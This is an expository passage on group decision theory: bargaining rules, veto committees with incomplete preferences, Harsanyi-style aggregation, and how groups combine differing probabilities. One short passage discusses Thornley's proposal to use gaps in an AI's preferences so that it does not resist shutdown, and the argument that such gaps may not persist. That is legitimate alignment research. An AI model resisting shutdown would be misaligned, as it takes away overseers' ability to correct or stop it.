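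Peitler draws two conditions from this definition. First, if the group's best option remains available when lotteries are added, it must still be among the best, because a lottery can't be better than all of its outcomes. Second, if two options are both best, so is every lottery between them.

The Nash solution meets the second condition but not the first. Suppose two members can each gain anything from 0 to 1, but at least one of them must get 0.5 or less, and they can't use lotteries. The Nash solution selects both (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), where the product of gains is 0.5. If lotteries become available, it selects only a fair coin flip between the two, which gives expected gains of (0.75, 0.75) and a product of 0.5625.

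The best-known alternative, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, fails in the same way. It gives each member the same fraction of the most that member could gain. Here it selects (0.5, 0.5) without lotteries and (0.75, 0.75) with them.

Peitler then looks for a rule that meets both conditions as well as efficiency, scale invariance, and weak forms of symmetry and contraction consistency. Under weak symmetry, if the members' positions are interchangeable and the group may choose (1, 0.5), it may also choose (0.5, 1). He thinks this is enough for fairness because the group then gives everyone equal consideration. Weak contraction consistency applies only when removing options leaves each member's best possible gain unchanged.

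Exactly one rule satisfies all six conditions. With the disagreement point at zero, let mᵢ be the most that member i could gain from the menu. The group chooses whatever maximises

u₁(x)/m₁ + … + uₘ(x)/mₘ.

This is relative utilitarian bargaining, which adds up the members' gains, each measured as a fraction of the most that member could gain.

The proof for two members starts with a menu containing (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, t) and (t, 1), for some t between 0 and 1. By efficiency and weak symmetry, the group selects both (1, t) and (t, 1). When we add lotteries, both must still be best, and so must every lottery between them. The group is therefore indifferent along the line on which the two gains add up to 1 + t. For any other menu on which each member's best gain is 1, we can choose t so that this line just touches the menu. By the weak form of contraction consistency, the group selects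 the points where they touch, which have the largest sum of gains. Scale invariance extends the result to every other menu.

Peitler also derives a version that gives each member a weight. If the members are moral theories, the weights are credences, and the disagreement point gives each theory the worst it could get, the rule maximizes expected choiceworthiness with every theory rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on the menu. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare Nash bargaining with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but this version of expected choiceworthiness is itself a bargaining rule.

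People who bargain this way have a reason to exaggerate how much they would gain, and Peitler designs a game to deal with this. Each player proposes an option and states what fraction of their best gain it would give each player. If everyone makes the same proposal, they carry it out. If there are two different proposals, the players take turns approving or rejecting the one whose stated fractions have the larger total. A player who rejects it chooses any option with a probability equal to the fraction stated for her, and otherwise everyone gets the disagreement outcome. Rejecting therefore gives her an expected gain equal to that fraction of her best gain, so she rejects whenever the proposal overstates her gain. Under Peitler's assumptions, which include that the players know one another's utilities, every equilibrium of the game gives a relative utilitarian outcome.

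### A new preference for every menu

On any one menu, a relative utilitarian group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so it has a VNM utility function for that menu. But the weights depend on the most each member could gain, which changes with the menu. Suppose two members have a fixed disagreement point of (0, 0) and can choose among three agreements: X, worth (10, 5); Y, worth (6, 10); and Z, worth (0, 15).

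| | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10/10 + 5/10 = 1.50 | 10/10 + 5/15 = 1.33 |
| Y | 6/10 + 10/10 = 1.60 | 6/10 + 10/15 = 1.27 |
| Z | | 0/10 + 15/15 = 1.00 |

The group chooses Y when Z isn't available and X when it is. Adding Z raises the second member's best possible gain from 10 to 15, so each unit of her utility counts for less. The Nash solution with the same disagreement point selects the same lottery on both menus, a 1/4 chance of X and a 3/4 chance of Y, worth (7, 8.75). Its ranking doesn't depend on whether Z is available, but it ranks this lottery above both X and Y, which no VNM-rational group could do.

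Peitler accepts this, since his definition of rationality doesn't require the preference to be the same on every menu. This may be enough for a group that will face only one menu, but a group that will face several can end up worse off than it had to, as Jenny's case shows. Under relative utilitarian bargaining, each of her decisions is a tie when she takes them separately, so she can satisfy a VNM preference both times and still end up with (−9, −9) when she could have had (9, 9).

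Peters and Wakker require a single preference to explain the choices from every menu, but it need not be a VNM preference. They prove that if a rule picks one efficient option from each menu, responds smoothly to changes in the menu and never produces a preference cycle, it maximises a single function of the bargainers' utilities. With two bargainers, contraction consistency is enough to prevent cycles.

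Peters and Wakker also prove that if two different points are equally good, the function must rank any mixture of them above both. A VNM preference is indifferent between two equally good lotteries and a mixture of them. So any rule that meets Peters and Wakker's conditions, including the Nash solution, violates Independence and cannot come from a VNM preference.

For example, a group might divide £100 between two people by maximising the sum of their gains in pounds. If they can transfer money without loss, every division is equally good. If the first person loses a penny from each pound he receives, the second should get everything, and vice versa. However the group breaks the tie, a tiny change in the cost of transfers can move the whole £100. For its choice to change smoothly, the group would need a reason to prefer divisions in the middle, which a VNM preference doesn't supply.

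Even if we allow ties and sudden jumps, no rule that meets Peitler's other conditions can both keep a VNM preference on each menu and satisfy contraction consistency in full. Full contraction consistency implies the weak form, so by Peitler's theorem such a rule would have to be relative utilitarian. But relative utilitarian bargaining fails the full form, as the example of X, Y and Z shows.

The group can avoid this problem by giving up scale invariance. Peitler shows that full contraction consistency and the remaining conditions then select the plain sum of the members' gains, which is the same VNM utility function on every menu. Suppose two people bargain over an item worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. Maximizing the plain sum gives it to the first. Scale invariance would require the group to treat them as though each valued the item at $50, so relative utilitarian bargaining would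 be indifferent between them. To use the plain sum, the group has to decide that a dollar counts equally for both, a kind of comparison that Nash's rule doesn't require.

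## Groups and markets in which every member has a veto

A group can avoid comparing one member's gains with another's by switching options only when no member objects. Partners in a small firm may work this way, and so do traders in a market, where every sale needs both sides' consent.

If each member vetoes any move that lowers her expected utility, the group finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when every member does, and it prefers L if some member also strictly prefers it. If one member prefers L and another prefers M, the group has no preference and keeps whichever it already has.

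Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as an example. John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a group has two members who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy first and the other ranks it last. The group's ranking then has two gaps, between anchovy and pepperoni and between anchovy and mushroom. We can't treat these gaps as ties, because transitivity would then make pepperoni and mushroom tie as well, and both members prefer pepperoni.

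Completeness fails, but transitivity and Independence hold. If every member finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then every member finds L at least as good as N. Mixing L and M with the same third lottery shrinks each member's difference in expected utility between them by the same proportion, so no member's preference between them changes.

Whether the group satisfies continuity depends on how we state the axiom. Suppose L, M and N are worth (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) to two members. The group prefers L to M and M to N, but any mixture of L and N gives the first member less than 1, so she objects to giving up M for it. The group therefore violates the continuity axiom in the first section. It does satisfy a different version, which applies when one sequence of lotteries converges to A and another converges to B. If the group finds each lottery in the first sequence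 at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then it finds A at least as good as B.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove a converse in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies transitivity, Independence and this second version of continuity, then there is a set of utility functions such that L is at least as good as M exactly when L has at least as much expected utility as M under every function in the set.

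With finitely many outcomes, the proof resembles the one for Harsanyi's theorem. By Independence, whether L is at least as good as M depends only on the difference L − M between their probability vectors. The differences for which the first lottery is at least as good as the second form a closed convex cone. If L − M lies outside the cone, a flat surface through the origin separates it from the cone. The coefficients in the surface's equation define a utility function that gives L lower expected utility than M. Whenever one lottery is at least as good as another, this function also gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second. The set of all utility functions with this last property represents the ranking. One person with gaps in her preferences therefore ranks lotteries exactly as some committee with vetoes would, though the committee may need infinitely many members.

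Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show how the veto rule differs from majority voting. Suppose a group finds L at least as good as M unless some coalition of its members unanimously prefers M. If each member counts as a coalition, this is the veto rule, which is transitive but can be incomplete. If there are three members and every pair counts as a coalition, it is majority voting, which is complete but can be intransitive. They prove that any ranking that satisfies Independence can be represented this way, with utility functions as the members. Given continuity, a transitive ranking can be represented using only coalitions of one, while in a complete ranking any two coalitions share a utility function.

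### Where the group ends up

John and David accept a trade only if it leaves neither of them worse off, so no dealer can make either of them worse off through a series of trades.

But their final pizza depends on the order of the offers. If they start with cheese and someone offers mushroom and then anchovy, they take the mushroom and keep it, because John vetoes anchovy. If anchovy comes first, they take and keep that instead, because David vetoes mushroom.

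In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argues that many systems we usually describe with one utility function are better described as committees of this kind. If a system has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, there is always a committee whose unanimous preferences match them. The size of the smallest such committee is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

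Wentworth extends this to preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as two states and look for a committee that ranks the states. A market also has a hidden state of this kind, namely who owns what. The traders will never all agree to a change that only moves wealth from one of them to another, so the market has no preference between two distributions of the same wealth.

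Wentworth left the case of uncertainty open, but the theorem of Dubra and colleagues already provides the committee when the probabilities are known and the preferences satisfy Independence.

### Peppers and mushrooms

Nate Soares, who also works on AI alignment, disputed these conclusions and turned his conversations with Wentworth into a written dialogue. Its first example is a market with two traders and two goods. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m, and Bob's is ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms, all or nothing.

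Suppose first that Alice owns almost everything, and then that Bob does:

| Main owner | Peppers | Mushrooms | Utility now | Utility after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6.75 | 6.81 |
| Bob | 10,000 | 20,000 | 6.30 | 6.27 |

Alice accepts and Bob refuses, although a mushroom costs one pepper in both markets. The price doesn't tell an outsider how the market will respond. (These holdings differ from Soares's, which are meant to give a price of three peppers per mushroom but contain a slip in the calculus. At that price both traders would refuse, because the offer pays only two and a half.)

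Soares replies that total quantities of peppers and mushrooms are the wrong outcomes to look at. The market could instead rank allocations, meaning how much of each good each person has. "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 25,000 peppers" are then different outcomes. This redescription is more natural than the ones the couple choosing a city needed, since Alice and Bob care which of them gets the peppers.

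But the ranking of allocations still has gaps. In the dialogue's second example, the market gets two offers:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

The market therefore never accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, but it passes up a series that would have left it better off for certain. A single trader can do the same. Suppose he refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can exploit him, but he would have gained a mushroom by accepting both trades. Money-pump arguments show only what is wrong with accepting a certain loss. Deriving a utility function also requires that the agent never pass up a certain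 gain, and Soares concedes that he has sometimes blurred the two requirements.

But he denies that capable traders would fail the second standard. Alice and Bob could accept both offers, and Alice could then give Bob one of her extra peppers, leaving each a pepper better off. If side payments are impossible, they could agree in advance on which offers to accept. Suppose the market will get one of two equally likely offers. Under one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and under the other, their roles are reversed. If they agree to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain about $500,000.

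Wentworth objects that the members can't just maximize their total utility, because each member's utilities have no fixed scale. Soares agrees that they need something more, such as a shared idea of a fair deal. He suggests the deal that gives each member a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals. The choice of scale doesn't affect which deal this is.

Wentworth's last answer is that many real systems can't make such agreements. The pancreas and the thalamus won't develop a separate exchange of energy at a special price, and participants in financial markets coordinate badly. Soares accepts this as a description and adds that many systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. So whether a group's gaps persist depends on the group, particularly on whether its members can make and keep agreements.

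### Signing away a veto

By 2023 Soares had persuaded Wentworth that *Why Subagents?* was wrong. The question had become more pressing because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. His proposal would work only if the gaps lasted. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members with vetoes have a reason to sign a contract that removes the gaps.

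Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If John gives up his veto in return for David giving up his, their averages rise to 2.5 and 2. They eat anchovy as often as before, but the rest of the time they now have pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

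The exchange can fail if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose the offer to swap mushroom for anchovy comes up a quarter of the time, and the offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up the other three quarters. If both give up their vetoes, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy is then the same as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom a quarter of the time, and John and David each gain 0.25 on average.

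A contract like this can help whenever the group prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of the other two. If there is no such trio, gaps behave like ties, because two options that both have a gap with a third must also have a gap with each other. We can therefore sort the options into levels, with gaps only within a level. By transitivity, everything on one level is better than everything on the next, so we can number the levels and use the numbers as utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group whose members can contract freely will end up maximising a utility function.

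This function only ranks pizzas, but a VNM-rational group must also rank lotteries over pizzas in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* made this point and suspected that the commitments that restore completeness might break Independence. Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it. The suspicion seems reasonable, since Alice and Bob in the example about cities had a complete ranking of lotteries and could commit to a plan, but still violated Independence.

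Thornley objects, also in the comments, that a group can stop passing up certain gains without filling its gaps. He proposes the Caprice rule, under which the group rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, and then chooses freely among the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule forbids them to keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both, but they may stop at anchovy.

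An agent that follows the Caprice rule doesn't behave as if its preferences were complete. It may trade A for B, trade back, and then refuse to trade A for a slightly improved version of B. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would show that it was indifferent between A and B, and it would accept the improvement.

Wentworth answers that the agent has to know in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley replies that it can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that after John and David swap mushroom for anchovy, there is a 50% chance that they can then get pepperoni. If they plan to take it, swapping raises David's expected utility from 1 to 2.5 and leaves John's at 2, so under the rule they must swap. If the chance is 40%, swapping lowers John's expected utility to 1.8, so there is a gap between swapping and not swapping, and they may do either.

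Thornley's rule suits one person with gaps better than it suits a group. Once John and David have the anchovy, David would rather keep it, so John can safely agree to the first swap only if David has promised to allow the second. A group that follows the rule therefore still needs an agreement, though a smaller one than a contract that settles every gap.

Other commenters doubt that the members can always reach an agreement. Contracts cost something to draw up. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private will sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises them. Another commenter imagines John and David slowly dying on a desert island while a rescue boat with room for one may be on its way. Neither will agree to be the one who stays, and the commenter expects one of them to kill the other.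 A coin toss would settle the matter only if the loser kept to the result.

### Markets that act like one consumer

Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell challenge them by arguing that, if the economists are right, traders are passing up gains, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

Economists usually ask the narrower question of whether a market's purchases depend only on prices and total income, so that a single consumer with all the income would buy the same things. One commenter who had searched the literature with a colleague found no general proof that a market lacks a complete ranking.

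W. M. Gorman answered this question in 1953. The division of income makes no difference exactly when, at any given prices, everyone spends an extra pound in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. In symbols, there has to be a way to write the highest utility that consumer i can reach, at prices p and with income y, as

vᵢ(p, y) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)y,

where b is the same function for everybody.

Alice and Bob fail this test. Alice spends two thirds of any income on peppers and Bob spends one third, so moving £3 from her to him reduces total spending on peppers by £1. But Gorman's condition doesn't require them to have the same tastes. If Bob bought ten mushrooms first and then spent the rest of his money as Alice does, they would pass, as long as he could afford the mushrooms.

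In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv also require the representative's preferences to have the same structure as those of the people she represents. Such an agent exists only if everyone's utility is linear in the quantities of goods, which rules out anyone who values a second mushroom less than the first.

Neither result shows that a market can't have preferences over allocations. The economist John Cochrane (2023) explains that a market has a representative agent if people can insure against every risk, including the risk of losing their jobs. With full insurance, they have no mutually beneficial trades left to make, and under the usual assumptions about their tastes, the resulting allocation maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights depend on what each person owned before buying the insurance, so two markets with the same people can maximise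 different sums.

Cochrane adds that people can't insure against every risk. He says that a more general representative agent still exists, but that its preferences depend on how consumption is distributed as well as on the total. In a model by George Constantinides and Darrell Duffie, for example, the value of the stock market depends on how much consumption varies from person to person. This is close to Soares's first reply, that the market ranks allocations rather than totals.

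### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

The veto rule is one of many that fit Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which the group and each of its members can have a set of utility functions.

Suppose each member is VNM-rational, and so has a single utility function, and the group finds L at least as good as M whenever every member does. Then each utility function in the group's set must rank L at least as high as M in these cases. By the argument from the section on Harsanyi, each of these functions is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights, plus a constant. The group therefore has a collection of possible weightings instead of the single weighting that Harsanyi's group has.

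The veto rule is the extreme case in which the group allows all non-negative weights. A group that allows a narrower range can override a member. Let w be David's share of the weight and 1 − w be John's. Anchovy is worth 2 more than mushroom to David and 1 less to John, so anchovy has the higher weighted sum if w is above 1/3. Anchovy is worth 1 more than pepperoni to David and 2 less to John, so pepperoni has the higher weighted sum if w is below 2/3.

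If the group allows any w from 0.4 to 0.6, it ranks the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, the same order that John and David get if they both sign away their vetoes. But the group still cannot rank some lotteries. A 3/4 chance of anchovy and a 1/4 chance of sausage is worth 1.25 more than pepperoni to David and 1.25 less to John, so which is better depends on whether w is above or below one half.

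If the members also have incomplete preferences, each of the group's utility functions combines one utility function from each member. If the group satisfies only Pareto indifference, its function may add one of a member's utility functions and subtract another of the same member's.

An example Thornley uses to explain gaps shows how they carry over. Carol is choosing between a career as an accountant, which scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and one as a musician, which scores 10 for love and 0 for money. She has two utility functions. The first gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and the second reverses these weights. Accountancy is worth 6 on the first and 4 on the second, while music is worth 4 and 6. The functions disagree, so she has no preference. A small raise for accountants, which increases their money score from 10 to 11, doesn't change this.

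Suppose Carol decides together with her husband, who has no gaps, and they add his utilities to hers. If music is worth 3 more than accountancy to him, music totals 7 and 9 against accountancy's 6 and 4, so the couple prefer music. If music is worth only 1 more to him, it totals 5 and 7 against accountancy's 6 and 4, and the couple have the same gap as Carol.

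## Members who disagree about probabilities

So far, the members of every group have agreed about probabilities. When Alice and Bob couldn't agree on a city, both still thought Bob had an 80% chance of a job in California. The VNM axioms assume this agreement, because they treat the probabilities in a lottery as given. That suits a roulette wheel but not a horse race, where each spectator has to judge the odds for herself. Economists call the first case risk and the second uncertainty, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

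In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to uncertainty. He described each option by its outcome in every possible state of the world, without any probabilities. A picnic, for instance, gives a miserable afternoon if it rains and a pleasant one if it stays dry. Call such a list a prospect. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among prospects meet seven axioms, there are a utility function u and a probability q(s) for each state s such that she ranks prospects by

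Σ q(s)u(xₛ),

where xₛ is the outcome in state s. Her preferences fix the probabilities uniquely, and we can read them off her bets. If she would rather win £10 if it rains than win £10 if it stays dry, she thinks rain is more likely than not.

Two of Savage's requirements matter here. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart to Independence, if two prospects have the same outcome in some state, that shared outcome doesn't affect which prospect an agent prefers. Under state independence, she ranks outcomes the same way whichever state occurs. Without state independence, we couldn't tell whether she bets on rain because she expects it or because money is more useful to her when it rains.

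### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who can fight a duel or call it off. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

Both men want the duel only because they disagree about who is likely to win. If both thought the first man would win with probability p, he would expect p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 and the second man would expect 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is, so at most one of them would want the duel.

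Suppose the pair maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of their utilities, using probabilities of its own. If the first man's utility has weight w and the other's has weight 1 − w, the group values the first man's victory at 6w − 5 and the other's at 1 − 6w. Unless one man has more than five sixths of the weight, neither result is better than no duel. The group therefore calls off the duel, whatever it believes about who would win, even though both men prefer to fight.

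### Why no compromise works

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any probabilities that all its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They proved that such a group must take its probabilities from a single member.

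In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the assumption that the group combines beliefs and values separately. They considered two expected-utility maximisers who have different probabilities and different utilities but agree that some outcome is better than another. The only expected-utility rankings that preserve every strict preference the two share are their own two rankings.

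The economist Philippe Mongin reached similarly dictatorial conclusions in 1995, working directly from Savage's axioms. For two members, the idea of the proof is short. Take prospects that give x if it rains and y if it stays dry. The members think the probability of rain is p₁ and p₂, and the group thinks it is q. As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Leaving out a constant,

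q u_G(x) + (1 − q)u_G(y) = c₁[p₁u₁(x) + (1 − p₁)u₁(y)] + c₂[p₂u₂(x) + (1 − p₂)u₂(y)].

If we change x and keep y fixed, the group weighs the members' gains in the ratio c₁p₁ to c₂p₂. If we change y and keep x fixed, it weighs them in the ratio c₁(1 − p₁) to c₂(1 − p₂). But the group must use the same utility function in both kinds of weather, so if each member cares about something that leaves the other indifferent, the two ratios must be equal. With positive weights, they are equal only if p₁ = p₂.

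For example, if the weights are equal and the members' probabilities of rain are 0.6 and 0.4, the first member's utility counts one and a half times as much as the second's when it rains and two thirds as much when it stays dry.

Giving up the sure-thing principle, as Diamond's hospital gives up Independence, isn't enough to escape. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, replaces it with a much weaker condition called dominance, under which one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. He keeps the VNM axioms for lotteries with known probabilities. If the members and the group meet these conditions, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, everyone must still maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. (The hospital escapes because it violates dominance too, by preferring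 a toss between two equally good outcomes to either of them.)

### Limiting the Pareto principle

Mongin called agreements like the duellists' "spurious unanimity", because their disagreement about the outcomes and their disagreement about the odds cancel out. Such agreements don't always lead to bad results. In one of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a prospect gives each of two members a utility of 20 in one state and -10 in the other. They gain in different states, and each gives a probability of 0.6 to the state in which he gains, so both expect 8. Mongin and Pivato think this agreement shouldn't bind the group either. But the members' utilities add up to 10 in both states, so a group that weights them equally would accept the prospect anyway. The duel is a better argument against the Pareto principle, because its total utility is negative whoever wins.

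Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to prospects that depend on events to which all members give the same probability, such as the toss of a coin everyone thinks is fair. They prove that a group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. As with Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative weights requires a stronger condition.

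Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also constrains the group's probabilities when members disagree. Suppose every member gives some event a probability of ½. They are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the prize if it doesn't. By the condition, the group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of ½. Gilboa and colleagues assume that we can divide events as finely as we like, which lets them extend this argument to show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it. This dependence must be linear because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up for both the group and its members.

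With equal weights, the group gives each duellist a 50% chance and calls off the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives the group no reason to want the duel, not that the duel would be wrong.

Mongin and Pivato object that agreement about a probability can be misleading. Suppose two members start with the same beliefs about three states. The first then privately learns that state 3 is false, and the second privately learns that state 1 is false.

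| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| First member now | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Second member now | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

One option pays both members 100 in states 1 and 3, and the other pays them 100 in state 2. Both members give the first option a 96% chance of paying. Because they agree on this probability, the restricted Pareto principle applies, and the group has to choose the first option. But if the members pooled their information, they would know that the true state is state 2, where the option they both prefer pays nothing.

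### What happens when the group learns

Averaging probabilities also causes trouble when everyone learns the same thing. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) changes the duel so that the second man doesn't mind dying, and he values losing at 0, the same as no duel. With equal weights, the group now values a win by the first man at 0.5 and a win by the second at −2. The second man wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

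| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The group gives each man an even chance of winning, so the duel has an expected utility of −0.75 and the group rejects it. Then both men learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its average by Bayes's rule, the first man's chance of winning rises to 0.50/0.60, or 83%, and the duel is worth 0.08. If each man updates first and the group then averages their beliefs, the first man's chance is 72% and the duel is worth −0.19. So a group that averages its members' current beliefs would plan to fight if this news arrived, but refuse once it did. Although the group maximises expected utility at each moment, it has the same problem as a couple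 who keep changing their fallback city.

Dietrich solves this with a geometric average. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies these together, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, the first man's chance after the news is 80% whether the group updates before or after it averages, and the duel is worth 0.01. Dietrich proves that with three or more states and fixed utilities, the group can always update by Bayes's rule only if it combines probabilities this way and adds up utilities. His theorem also assumes that small changes in the members' preferences produce only small changes in the group's, and that when members have identical beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.

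A geometric average also gives the right answer in Mongin and Pivato's example. Each member has ruled out a different state, so the average is zero for both of those states and the group becomes certain of state 2. But a member who wrongly gives a state zero probability rules it out for the whole group.

The geometric average also has a problem when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one member gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both give the first state a 50% chance. The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and after we rescale them to sum to 1, the group gives the first state about 56%. If we merge the other two states into one, the group gives it 50%. The group's probability for a state its members agree about therefore depends on how finely we divide the other possibilities.

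Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also often shift when they consider more possibilities. He adds that agreement about one event may rest on disagreement about others. Two people might both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because she thinks the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, and the other because she thinks they denied it and were wrong. The group might have good reason not to adopt a belief that its members base on contradictory views.

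Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo question whether one theorem should determine both the group's utilities and its probabilities. How much each member's interests count is an ethical question, while what the group should believe depends on evidence. The best way to combine members' opinions also varies from case to case. So they look for prospects on which even members with very different beliefs nearly agree.

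Suppose the outcome depends on the nth decimal digit of an unknown number between 0 and 1. One member may think the number is close to 1 and another that it is close to 0. But if each spreads his probability smoothly over the range, both give each possible value of the digit a probability close to 10% when n is large. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo call this almost-objective uncertainty. Their Pareto principle applies only to the members' preferences in the limit, as the outcomes depend on later and later digits. This is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it does not determine the group's probabilities. A separate principle covers prospects with two possible outcomes that all the members rank the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, this second principle makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of the members'. A group can reject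 it and still accept the result about utilities.

The drawback is that the main principle hardly ever applies directly, since few decisions depend on the twentieth decimal place. That doesn't matter for the original duel, which a group with equal weights rejects whatever probabilities it uses. For most decisions, though, the group will need some other way to choose its probabilities.

### Rewarding the member who was right

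All these repairs let the group override its members when those members agree for conflicting reasons. Members whose consent the group needs to act may not accept this. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider people, companies or states that jointly create an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, to make decisions for them. They assume that the members want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each member judges policies by their own beliefs.

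In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

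A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't do this. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below one third, and cuts the cake in half if her share is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

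Critch and Russell prove that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the weights have to change as the agent makes observations. After observations o, the agent maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁ + w₂P₂(o)E₂,

where wᵢ is member i's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that the member's original beliefs give to those observations, given the agent's actions, and Eᵢ is the member's expected utility according to his or her own updated beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all of it.

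A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the members' initial expected utilities, by the earlier argument about convex sets. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, this sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary person who is unsure whether Alice or Bob is right about how the world works and which utilities to use. She gives probability w₁ to Alice being right about both and w₂ to Bob being right about both. As she observes the world, she uses Bayes's rule to shift probability towards the member whose beliefs better predicted her observations.

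The shift can leave one member with almost no influence. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and a cake arrives every day, which Alice thinks has a 60% chance of being red and Bob thinks has a 40% chance. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. Once there have been ten more red cakes than green ones, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and Alice has 98% of the weight. Bob agreed to this contract because he expected more green cakes than red ones, which would have shifted the weight to him. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the members still uphold it after their bets are settled.

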